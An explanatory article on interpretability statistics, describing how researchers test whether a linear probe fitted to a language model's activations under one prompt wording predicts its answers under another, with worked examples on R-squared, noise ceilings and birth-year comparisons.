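# Cross-pattern consistency tests: does what a probe decodes under one prompt predict a language model's answers under another?

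## What does a cross-pattern test ask of a language model?

A cross-pattern consistency test checks whether a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, uses the same internal information to answer two differently worded questions. Researchers record the model's internal state while it processes one form of question, fit a simple statistical model that estimates some quantity from that state, and compare the estimates with the language model's answers to the other form. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs.

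The question "When was Cristiano born?" calls for a year, while "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" calls for a yes or a no. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to show a gap in earlier work, which had looked for birth years inside models only during simple recall. It was unknown whether the same machinery takes part in comparisons. The obvious way for a model to answer the second question is to retrieve 1985 for Cristiano Ronaldo and 1987 for Lionel Messi and compare them. But people have written a great deal about the two players, so a model could also have learned from its training text that Ronaldo is older, and answer without using either year. Both methods give "yes", so a single answer can't show which one the model used.

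### Activations, layers and positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. A ten-token question therefore produces 320 lists, and an experimenter has to decide which to use.

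Researchers often record the activation at the last token of a name. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for tens of thousands of places, historical figures and works of art. In models of this type, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. At the end of "Cristiano", the model has processed "When was Cristiano" in one case and "Was Cristiano" in the other, and has not yet reached "born" in either. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that training therefore favours a representation of the person that would suit any question that might follow. If they are right, the same birth-year estimate should appear under many wordings.

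The other usual choice is the final token of the whole prompt, which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used because information from the entire sentence can reach it. The choice of position limits how much the activations from two prompts can differ. If both prompts are identical up to the end of the name, their activations at that point are identical too, so comparing them tests nothing. Information from earlier in a prompt can also be decoded at later positions. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 7B addition questions and could recover each input number from the activations at every later position. However, when they overwrote the activations at most of those positions in a related model, the answer barely changed.

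### Probes

A probe is a simple statistical model that turns an activation vector into an estimate. Most probes in this literature are linear. They multiply each number in the vector h by a weight, then add up the results and a constant to give the readout w·h + b. Experimenters choose the weights to minimise the squared error on a set of training items, usually with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a thousand or so training items could fit the data perfectly by chance. Experimenters then check the readouts on items not used in the fitting. For a yes-or-no property, a function converts w·h + b into a probability.

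The probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along that direction changes the readout, while moving it at right angles to the direction doesn't. This is why researchers speak of a "truth direction" or a "birth-year direction", and why they can compare two probes by the angle between their directions.

Probing is a little over a decade old. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because they take measurements in many places without changing the network. Belinkov's review is mostly about how to interpret probe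 results. A probe can extract a surprising amount of information from a network with random weights, so a raw score means little without a baseline. A flexible probe may also memorise its training data, and a property can be decodable from a model that doesn't use it.

### Why success under one prompt leaves the question open

Suppose a probe accurately recovers birth years under the prompt "When was X born?". The fitting procedure has found a combination of activation values that correlates with birth year under that wording, but nothing in the procedure selects for a combination that also does so under another.

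Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored nearly all true statements as false and false ones as true. A probe that tracked whether the city and the country belong together would produce this result. From the middle layers on, the probes worked for both kinds of sentence. Scores on the original statements were near-perfect in both ranges of layers, so they could not show which probes would fail on negated statements.

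Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of wording more directly, on probes meant to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by averaging a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average over ordinary-looking prompts. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and put the same task text in all 36 pairings. Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means that they point the same way. Two directions from different pairs of framings had a similarity of about 0.37, an angle of roughly 68 degrees. The first figure is so high partly because the task text is identical on both sides of the subtraction. On another group's prompts, where the task text differs between the two sides, Noël found 0.931,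 which is still far above 0.37. The directions have something in common across framings, but most of each one depends on the particular wording.

Trying several prompts doesn't show whether the information lies along the same direction under each one if every prompt gets its own probe. Gurnee and Tegmark put explicit questions such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the place names, refitted the probes, and found that accuracy hardly changed. So the information is recoverable under each prompt, but each new probe could have read it along a different direction.

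### Four ways to build the test

A prompt pattern is a fixed form of wording into which the experimenter inserts an item x, here a person. For a pattern A, h_A(x) is the model's activation vector when it processes the pattern with x inserted, at a layer and position the experimenter chooses, and y_A(x) is the model's answer. For a second pattern B, h_B(x) and y_B(x) are defined in the same way. The probe f_A is fitted to predict y_A(x) from h_A(x).

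The answer to "Was X born before Y?" depends on Y as well as X, so an experimenter who uses comparison questions must also decide how to handle Y. One option is to keep Y the same for every X. Another is to ask about many pairs and reduce the answers to one number per item. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which it chose to do, and fitted a score to each of 6,000 tasks so that the scores best accounted for the choices. A third option is to predict "yes" for a pair whenever the readout for X is earlier than the readout for Y. This requires precise readouts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), where the task was to pick the larger of two numbers, such predictions became less accurate when the numbers were within a factor of two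 of each other.

Four designs built from these pieces are in common use, all scored on items the probe did not see in training.

| Design | Fit a probe from | Then compare | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-pattern score | h_A(x) to y_A(x) | f_A(h_A(x)) with y_A(x) | Can a probe recover the model's answers to A from its activations under A? |
| Readout comparison | h_A(x) to y_A(x) | f_A(h_A(x)) with y_B(x) | Does the quantity decoded under A line up with the answers to B? |
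| Refitted cross-prediction | h_A(x) to y_B(x) | the new probe's readout with y_B(x) | Do the activations under A hold any linearly readable information about the answers to B? |
| Frozen transfer | h_A(x) to y_A(x) | f_A(h_B(x)) with y_B(x) | Does the direction found under A carry the same quantity under B? |

The within-pattern score comes from ordinary probing, and the readout comparison and frozen transfer both depend on it. If a probe can't recover birth years from the direct question, we learn very little from its failure to predict comparisons.

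The readout comparison comes closest to the question about the footballers. But the better the probe, the closer its readouts come to y_A(x). With a perfect probe, the comparison reduces to output agreement, the correlation between the model's answers under A and under B, which anyone could measure without examining the model's activations.

Refitted cross-prediction is more permissive, since the new weights can use any information in h_A(x) that correlates with the answers to B, even if it plays no part in answering A. Gilg and colleagues recorded activations while the model processed a single task, with no alternative present, and fitted a probe to scores they had derived from its choices between pairs of tasks. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe's readouts on new tasks correlated with those scores at about 0.87, so the activations contained information about how the model would choose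 before it was given a choice.

Frozen transfer is the stricter design: the experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the probe's weights fixed. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on the model's default behaviour, then applied it to activations recorded while the model was under instructions to play an evil character. The character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default ones (−0.146), yet the frozen probe's predictions correlated positively, though weakly, with the character's preferences (+0.243). A readout comparison using readouts from the default prompt would presumably have given a correlation near or below zero, because those readouts follow the default preferences. The two designs can give opposite results for the same model, so a paper that reports "transfer" without saying which it used omits essential information.

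Papers use different names for frozen transfer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses "cross-regime probe transfer", in which a probe learns to identify one of five hidden concepts under one combination of training and prompting conditions and is then tested on all the others. *Rift* (2026) uses "cross-format" transfer to check whether a deception probe responds to lying or just to the roleplay template that elicited the lies. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) uses "cross-set probe transfer" between passages full of emotion words and clinical vignettes without them. In every model, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better than probes trained on the emotion words, so both directions are worth testing separately. An older technique from brain imaging, which Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) reviewed in *Multivariate cross-classification*, is also frozen transfer. Researchers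 train a classifier on brain activity in one setting, test it on activity in another, and take success as a sign that the region represents something common to both.

### True values or the model's own answers

So far the probe's target has been y_A(x), the answer the model gives. Many studies instead use the true value, which is the same number when the model is right. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, trained on real coordinates and dates. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, instead asked the model for each quantity first and trained on its answers.

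When the model is wrong, a probe that has learned the model's own answers and one that has learned true values can predict different answers. Suppose a model places the birth of a composer in 1891, when she was actually born in 1874, and is asked whether she was born before a painter whom it correctly places in 1880. If the model uses a single stored estimate for both questions, it should wrongly answer "no". The first probe reads about 1891 and predicts that answer. If the second probe has learned true values well enough to read 1874, it predicts "yes", and an experimenter using it would record an inconsistency even though the model relied on the same wrong date both times.

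*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) suggests that a true-value probe can decode part of a correct answer that the model fails to report. The study used 800 three-digit additions, half of which Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly. One set of probes learned the first digit of the model's answer and another learned the first digit of the correct sum. In the later layers, both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. These probes were nonlinear; linear probes did poorly, and the digits turned out to lie roughly on a circle. Checking whether the two readouts disagreed was enough to flag most of the model's errors. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine partial, noisy traces of the right answer. Even so, the result is a problem for consistency tests, because the activations can support two different readouts for the same item, and the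 choice of training target determines which one the experimenter gets.

El-Shangiti and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding people whose birth years the model got wrong and comparisons it got wrong. This is sensible for studying how a model handles facts it knows, but it removes every item on which the two targets differ. On the remaining items, any source of correct birth years would predict the model's comparisons, whether or not the model uses a stored year to make them.

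## How is the score calculated, and what does R-squared count?

Suppose an experimenter has recorded activations and answers for a few thousand people under two patterns, A and B. The rest of the calculation is ordinary regression, but small choices in it can turn a good score into a bad one for the same language model.

### Splitting the items

Each item must stay in the same set, training or test, under every pattern. If the probe trains on Cristiano Ronaldo's activation under "When was X born?", he can't be a test item under "Was X born before Y?". A probe with thousands of weights can partly memorise individual people, and a name's activations are likely to be similar under the two wordings. The probe could then recover Ronaldo's birth year under the second wording because it trained on his activation under the first, even if it learned nothing that generalises to other people.

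Comparison questions contain two items, so both have to come from the same side of the train-test split. Scores estimated from comparisons can also leak information across the split. When a model chooses between a training task and a test task, the choice affects the estimated scores of both, so any noise in it ends up on both sides. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by measuring preferences in two independent runs, one for fitting and one for testing, with separate tasks in each.

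Near-duplicates also belong on the same side of the train/test split. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, probed a robot-control model for object positions. They kept all the frames of an episode on the same side because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used prompts from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests that sound alarming with unsafe ones. Each type of prompt was held out together with its counterpart because the two share alarming words.

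### Fitting the probe

Ridge regression picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y_A(x) − w·h_A(x) − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training items and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the experimenter first subtracts the training means from the activations and the answers, there is a direct solution:

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

Each row of H is one item's activation vector, y contains the answers, and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary least squares. A larger λ shrinks the weights, most strongly along directions in which the training activations barely vary, where a fit would mostly reflect noise.

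The penalty can matter a lot. In *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, Vakalis (2026) probed world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. On activations of 768 numbers, unpenalised probes predicted some quantities far worse than a constant guess would have. Language models usually have longer activations, so the risk of this failure is greater for them unless the training set is very large.

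The experimenter chooses λ by trying several values and comparing them on items held out from the training data. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 to choose λ and another 1,000 to test the result. When there are fewer items, cross-validation makes better use of them. The experimenter divides the items into folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses two folds and chooses λ separately within each training fold.

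In frozen transfer, the experimenter has to choose both λ and the layer using only pattern A's data. Someone who tries ten values of λ and keeps the one that works best under pattern B has used B's answers to build the probe.

Standardisation is easier to overlook. The penalty treats all weights alike, so experimenters usually rescale each number in the activation vector to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training items. When they apply the probe to B, they should reuse A's means and standard deviations. *Linear Probes Transfer* does this when moving probes from a base model to models derived from it. Standardising B's activations with B's own means would erase any constant shift between the two wordings before the probe was applied. That may be reasonable, but it's a partial refit, and a paper that does it should report it as one.

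The score also depends on the number of training items. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) revisits a study that predicted people's sociability from 1,821 variables. Those variables could explain about 22% of the differences between people, but ridge regression achieved an R-squared of only 0.088 on new people. With a larger sample, it would have explained more of the 22%. If one pattern has 4,000 usable training items and another has 800, perhaps because the model often refuses to answer, their probes will differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Cutting every training set to the same size removes this source of difference.

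### Filling the table

With several patterns, the results go into a table that has a row for each training pattern and a column for each test pattern. For two patterns and frozen transfer, it looks like this:

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on A** | Within-pattern score for A | Transfer from A to B |
| **Trained on B** | Transfer from B to A | Within-pattern score for B |

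The within-pattern score in each column shows how well a probe does when trained directly on that pattern. A transfer score of 0.5 from A to B is close to what B's own probe achieves if that probe scores 0.55, but far below it if that probe scores 0.95.

The table doesn't have to be symmetric. Gilg and colleagues filled a seven-by-seven table of correlations for the personas they had prompted a model to adopt. The two directions of a pair typically differed by 0.19, and the largest difference was 0.45. A good within-pattern score is also a poor guide to which probe will transfer. The probe trained on a "contrarian" persona was the least accurate at predicting its own persona's preferences but transferred best, while the "slacker" probe was the most accurate on its own persona and transferred worst.

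Tables grow quickly when experimenters vary more than the wording. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* crosses two training protocols, two strengths of training and four prompting conditions, which gives a 16-by-16 table at each of four layers. Reporting only the best of more than 200 off-diagonal cells would be misleading.

Experimenters often use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a cell's score. They draw test items at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test set, recompute the score, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of these scores gives an interval. If they use the same draws for every cell, which is called a paired bootstrap, they can also compute intervals for the differences between cells. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses this method to compare a probe carried over from another model with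 the target model's own probe.

A bootstrap interval accounts only for variation in what the experimenter resampled. Vakalis compared five sizes of a world model and found a rank correlation of −0.90 between a measure of error and success at the task. Resampling the 1,500 test situations gave an interval from −0.90 to −0.70. This is narrow for five data points because the models themselves were not resampled, and Vakalis notes that five is a small number. Similarly, with only two prompt patterns, a bootstrap over people can show that the score would hold for other people, but not that it would hold for other wordings.

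### What R-squared counts

Write f for the probe's readout, y for the model's answer, and m for the mean answer. Then

R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − m)²

with both sums over the test items. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, treat this as a contest between two predictors: the fitted one and a rival that gives every item the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the rival scores 0. There is no lower limit, because a readout can be wrong by any amount.

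R-squared equals the square of the correlation coefficient r when a least-squares line is scored on its own training data, but on new data the two can be very different. Suppose the model's answers to five items under B are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Their mean is 30, and guessing 30 every time gives a total squared error of 1,000.

| Readouts | r | Squared correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
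| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22, 26, 30, 34, 38 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 42, 46, 50, 54, 58 | 1 | 1 | −1.36 |
| 38, 34, 30, 26, 22 | −1 | 1 | −0.96 |

The readouts 22 to 38 are in the right order and evenly spaced, so the correlation is perfect, but they are too close together. The errors are 12, 6, 0, 6 and 12, their squares add up to 360, and R-squared is 1 − 360/1,000 = 0.64. Adding 20 to every readout leaves the correlation at 1 but raises the sum of squared errors to 2,360, so R-squared falls to −1.36. In the last row, the readouts are in reverse order but the squared correlation is still 1, which is a good reason to report r with its sign.

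A little algebra shows where the difference comes from:

R² = r² − (r − s_f/s_y)² − (d/s_y)²

Here s_f and s_y are the standard deviations of the readouts and the answers, and d is the difference between their means. The second term lowers the score when the readouts are too spread out or too bunched, and the third lowers it when they are too high or too low on average. In the example, the spread of the readouts is 0.4 times that of the answers, which lowers the score by 0.36. The difference of 20 between the means lowers it by another 2.

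When a probe is tested on the prompt pattern it was trained on, the penalties for mean and spread are usually small, because fitting has already matched both. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a probe for the size of numbers in scientific papers had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values and an R-squared of 0.51, almost exactly the square of the correlation. Under a different prompt, the penalties can be large. If the new wording adds the same vector v to every item's activation, every readout shifts by w·v. The items stay in the same order, but R-squared may fall sharply.

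The same paper reports R-squared for probes tested on different ways of writing numbers. A probe trained on both ordinary decimals and scientific notation scored above 0.998. One trained only on decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. An R-squared of 0.56 could come from readouts in perfect order but on the wrong scale, or from readouts on the right scale with a lot of scatter, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model represents size differently in the two notations. Reporting the correlation too would have helped distinguish a scale error from scatter.

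R-squared also depends on which mean the baseline uses. Hawinkel and colleagues define it with the mean of the training answers, while much software uses the mean of the test answers. The choice hardly matters for two random halves of one dataset, but it can matter a lot for two prompt patterns. Suppose the readouts of 42 to 58 come from a probe trained on pattern A, where the answers averaged 50. Against a baseline of 50, which has a squared error of 3,000, the readouts score +0.21 instead of the −1.36 they score against the mean of B's answers. The mean of B's answers is the harder baseline to beat, and it is the natural one for testing whether the probe distinguishes items under B.

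### Refitting a slope and an intercept

A compromise between judging the raw readouts and looking only at the correlation is to keep the probe's direction but fit a new slope and intercept on training items under B. In the example, multiplying the readouts 22 to 38 by 2.5 and subtracting 45 gives exactly 10 to 50. For the shifted readouts, the slope is the same and the intercept is −95. R-squared then equals the squared correlation on the items used for the fit, and it will usually be a little lower on new items.

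Fitting only a slope and a constant is far more restrictive than refitted cross-prediction, which for Llama-3.1-8B would refit 4,096 weights and a constant. It can correct a difference in units but can't produce a new direction. A negative slope would reverse the old direction, though, and turn the last row of the table into a perfect score. The experimenter should therefore report the sign of the slope or require it to be positive.

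The appropriate score depends on the hypothesis. If the claim is that a model retrieves one birth year and uses it under both wordings, raw R-squared is the right test, because both prompts share a unit and a readout that is 20 years out is a real failure. If prompt A asks for a year and prompt B yields a preference score or a rating from 1 to 10, raw R-squared is meaningless, and the only sensible choice is correlation or a refitted slope and intercept. When the units match, reporting both kinds of score takes little extra work.

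### Negative scores

Negative R-squared values are common in transfer tables. Ruiz and colleagues trained probes on a robot's normal scenes and tested them on scenes with changes such as a new camera angle or lighting. For the position of the object the robot was handling, the median transfer R-squared was about −1.32 for one set of activations and −3.33 for another. Fresh probes trained on the altered scenes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the position was still decodable. The probes had no penalty on their weights, which may have made the failures more extreme.

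In their plots, Ruiz and colleagues replaced every value below −1 with −1 and marked those points with open symbols. This flooring keeps one very low value from compressing the rest of the graph, but it does more harm in averages. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −3.3 have a mean of −0.73, which flooring raises to 0.03. The median is 0.5 either way. A sensible practice is to floor values only for display, keep the raw numbers in a table and summarise them with medians.

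Replacing negative gains in R-squared with zero can create a positive result from noise. When the true gain is zero, random error makes some estimates positive and others negative, so setting only the negative ones to zero leaves an average above zero. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure how much a model's activations add to a prediction that already uses the probabilities of its answer tokens. Its largest gain, 0.38, is far too big for this bias to matter. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same upward bias in a different statistic with a floor at zero.

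Cross-validation can also produce strange R-squared values. The experimenter can add up the squared errors from all folds and compute R-squared once, or compute it in each fold and average the results. Hawinkel and colleagues call these methods pooling and averaging. If a small fold happens to contain people born within a few years of one another, guessing the fold's mean birth year leaves very little error to improve on, so the fold may have a large negative score that pulls down the average. Pooling is less vulnerable to this problem.

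### The noise ceiling

No probe can predict randomness in the answers. Suppose the experimenter asks B's question several times, and 80% of the variance in the answers is stable across repeats while the other 20% is noise. A predictor that output each item's exact stable value would still score only 0.8 against the recorded answers. A probe with an R-squared of 0.6 therefore achieves three quarters of the maximum possible score.

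Averaging repeats raises the ceiling. If σ_s² is the stable variance and σ_n² the noise variance of one answer, the ceiling for an average of K answers is

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/K)

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) uses this ratio to describe the reliability of language models' answers. If a single answer is half signal and half noise, its ceiling is 0.5, and averaging four such answers raises the ceiling to 0.8.

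The two variances are unknown, so researchers often estimate the ceiling by split-half reliability. With four answers per item, they average two of them, average the other two, and correlate the two averages across items. In this example the correlation, c, would be about 0.67. Each half contains only two answers and is noisier than the full average, so they apply the Spearman–Brown correction, 2c/(1 + c), which raises the estimate to 0.8.

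That 0.8 is a ceiling for R-squared. The ceiling for a correlation is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89. Maier and colleagues warn that brain researchers often confuse the two, which leads to misleading claims about how well a model performs. For a probe with a correlation of 0.7, dividing by 0.8 instead of its square root gives 88% of the attainable correlation rather than the correct 78%.

If both sides of a comparison are noisy, the ceiling is lower still. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares human ratings of images with network predictions and takes the square root of the product of their reliabilities as the limit. Output agreement also compares two noisy quantities, so if each set of answers has a reliability of 0.8, their correlation can't be expected to exceed 0.8, even if the stable values are identical. A probe's readouts may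 contain less noise than the answers it was trained on, and a probe can score higher than output agreement for this reason alone. This matters when correcting a transfer score for agreement.

### Why repeats aren't enough for language models

Researchers often run language models with deterministic decoding, which sets the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to zero so that the model always outputs its most probable next token. If a model gives 51% probability to 1874 and 49% to 1891 as a composer's birth year, it will answer 1874 every time. The repeats agree perfectly, so the estimated ceiling is 1 and doesn't reflect the near tie.

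*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated answers to one wording with answers to equivalent wordings. Under deterministic decoding, repeated runs differed in correctness in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. The paper also tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B with some randomness allowed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its answers differed in 6.6% of repeats and in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. Rewording had more effect than resampling in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was a model that got about 1% of the questions right and so had little room to vary.

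The experimenter can estimate the ceiling for pattern B by writing several paraphrases of it, collecting one deterministic answer to each, and computing split-half reliability across paraphrases. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) measures sensitivity to wording with the same kind of data, one answer per paraphrase under a fixed decoding rule. The experimenter can also use the average over the paraphrases as the target instead of the single answer.

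A paraphrase ceiling assumes that differences between wordings are noise, but they might be predictable. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in the same answers under two prompt layouts, with deterministic decoding, and the ratings correlated at only 0.63. If the two sets of ratings were equally reliable and differed only by noise, 0.63 would be the highest attainable R-squared for a single rating. Yet a probe trained and tested within one of the layouts reached about 0.75, because the activations contain information about how the model will respond to that exact prompt, including quirks that don't carry over to the other one. The paraphrase ceiling is therefore appropriate for judging predictions of the part of an answer that survives rewording, but not for judging a within-pattern score.

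Maier and colleagues show that some common estimators also put the ceiling too low when responses to a repeated stimulus vary for reasons other than noise. In the brain recordings they studied, the same stimulus may evoke different but reproducible responses on different occasions, and the estimators count some of those differences as noise. Paraphrases that change how the model understands the question would cause the same problem, making the probe's share of the ceiling look higher than it is.

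### Rankings and pairwise choices

Spearman correlation replaces the readouts and the answers with their ranks and correlates the ranks. It is suitable when a few values are huge, or when the readout should rise with the answer but not necessarily in a straight line. Readouts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for populations of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 have an ordinary correlation of 0.76 and a Spearman correlation of 1. Taking logarithms of the populations would also raise the ordinary correlation to 1, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* probes for the logarithm of each number. The disadvantage of Spearman correlation is that swapping two nearly tied items lowers the score as much as swapping two adjacently ranked items whose values are far apart.

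When pattern B asks the model to choose between two items, the Bradley–Terry model can turn the choices into one number per item. It assumes that each item i has a score θ_i and that the language model picks i over j with probability

e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance. The experimenter searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Gilg and colleagues used a similar model, the Thurstonian model, which assumes normally distributed noise.

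The choices must be collected carefully, because the order and labels of the options affect which one a language model picks. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) presented every pair from a set of 50 items in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels for the options.

Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The spread is also hard to interpret, since it grows as the choices become more consistent. If a model always picks the higher-ranked item, the best-fitting scores move apart without limit unless the experimenter penalises large values. A raw R-squared between readouts and such scores would depend on both the zero point and the spread, which is a good reason to use correlation, as Gilg and colleagues did.

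Sometimes no single list of scores describes the choices. Chawla and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose in dilemmas about a runaway car to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all cases across seven models and four sets of items, a single ranking plus random noise could not account for the inconsistencies, and controlling for wording and order did not remove them. But the problem varied a lot between models. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 3 12B's answers on three of the four sets, including city populations. Before blaming a low cross-pattern score on the probe, an experimenter should check how well the item scores predict choices that were not used to estimate them.

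### Yes-or-no answers

Accuracy, the obvious measure for yes-or-no answers, depends on a threshold. If a new wording raises every readout by the same amount, a truth probe might classify every statement as true and get 50% on a balanced test, even though every true statement still has a higher readout than every false one. AUROC, the probability that a random positive example has a higher readout than a random negative one, would still be 1. Like correlation, it does not change when the readouts are shifted or rescaled. Kumaran and colleagues used R-squared for a model's stated confidence, which they treated as a number, and AUROC for whether its answer was correct.

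An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and one near 0 means the probe separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. The early-layer truth probes that misjudged negated statements would score near 0. Some analysts subtract any value below 0.5 from 1, which would make this failure look like a success.

### Comparing the probes' directions

All the scores so far compare readouts with answers. Cosine similarity instead compares two probes directly, dividing the dot product of their weight vectors by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it requires no test items. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

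A low cosine is weak evidence that two probes read different information. If two numbers in the activation vector are always equal, one probe can put all its weight on the first and another all its weight on the second. Their cosine is then 0, but their readouts are identical. Real activations contain many such strong correlations. In Gilg and colleagues' table, the probes for different personas had an average cosine of 0.09, with a maximum of 0.31, yet their transfer correlations averaged about 0.44. Even for a single persona, removing one source of tasks from the training data and refitting could lower the cosine with the original probe to 0.705. A cosine between probes fitted under different prompts means little without a baseline like this one, from refits under the same prompt.

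The cosine also depends on the scale of each number in the activation vector, so both probes need the same standardisation. *Linear Probes Transfer* divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before it compares directions. Applying both probes to the same activations and correlating their readouts is more informative, because a difference in direction then matters only to the extent that the activations vary along it.

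## Do numbers decoded from one kind of prompt match the answers to another?

Heinzerling and Inui found directions in the activations of Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta, that tracked the birth year the model gave when asked directly. They ended their paper by asking whether, if the activations for Albert Einstein and Karl Popper lay in the right order along such a direction, the model would also say correctly which of them was born earlier. El-Shangiti and colleagues, a group that includes Heinzerling and Inui, took up the question later in 2024.

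The earlier study had already shown that these directions affect direct answers. The probe's readouts had an R-squared of 0.91 with the model's own answers for birth years, but only 0.43 for the elevation of places. Heinzerling and Inui then edited the activations. As they took larger steps along one direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year moved from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. The same kind of edit also changed answers to other questions. Across 100 people, the size of the edit had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the stated birth year and 0.68 with the stated year of death. Some spillover is reasonable, since moving a birth by a century should probably move the death too. But Heinzerling and Inui suspected that they had partly found a general scale from small to large, which the model turns into years or metres depending on the question.

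### Partial least squares

Both studies fitted their probes by partial least squares, which limits how many directions a linear probe can use. After the training means are subtracted from the activations H and the target values y, the first direction is proportional to Hᵀy, so each number in the activation vector is weighted in proportion to its covariance with the target. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.1 with birth year, while another has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9. The second number's weight is then 1.8 times the first's. Principal component analysis, a common alternative that ignores the target, would favour the first number because it varies more.

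Projecting each activation onto this direction gives one value per item, called the first component. The procedure subtracts the part of the activations that this component accounts for, finds the next direction from what is left, and repeats. A regression then predicts the target from the components. This is still a linear readout, but with only five components it has little freedom to fit noise.

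### Birth years inside comparison questions

El-Shangiti and colleagues drew 5,000 people and places from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Llama 3 8B for birth years, death years and latitudes. They tried ten wordings for each property. With the best wording for each, the model got 72.3% of the birth years right, 67.0% of the death years, and 72.0% of the latitudes when rounded to a whole degree. The researchers discarded every item the model got wrong and built 5,000 comparison questions from the rest, such as "Was X born prior to Y?"

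Because of this filter, the true value of each remaining item is also the model's answer to the direct question. Accuracy on the comparisons therefore measures how well the model's comparisons agree with its direct answers. A model that retrieved both values and compared them without error would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best wordings reached 75.6% for births, 74.8% for deaths and 56.0% for latitudes. A model that correctly compared the two birth years in half of the cases and guessed in the other half would score about 75%.

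The wording of the comparison mattered a lot. "Is X older than Y?" gave 74.5%, close to the best result, but "Was X born first compared to Y?" gave exactly 50%. The model had given the right birth years for all these people, so it either failed to use them under the second wording or failed to turn the comparison into the requested answer.

For the probing experiment, El-Shangiti and colleagues also removed the comparisons that the model got wrong. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name while the model processed a comparison question, and fitted a five-component probe to the true values. R-squared exceeded 0.8 for all three properties. Probes for birth years also exceeded 0.8 in two other models of similar size, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. El-Shangiti and colleagues describe these scores as goodness of fit and do not mention a separate test set, so scores for new people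 may be lower.

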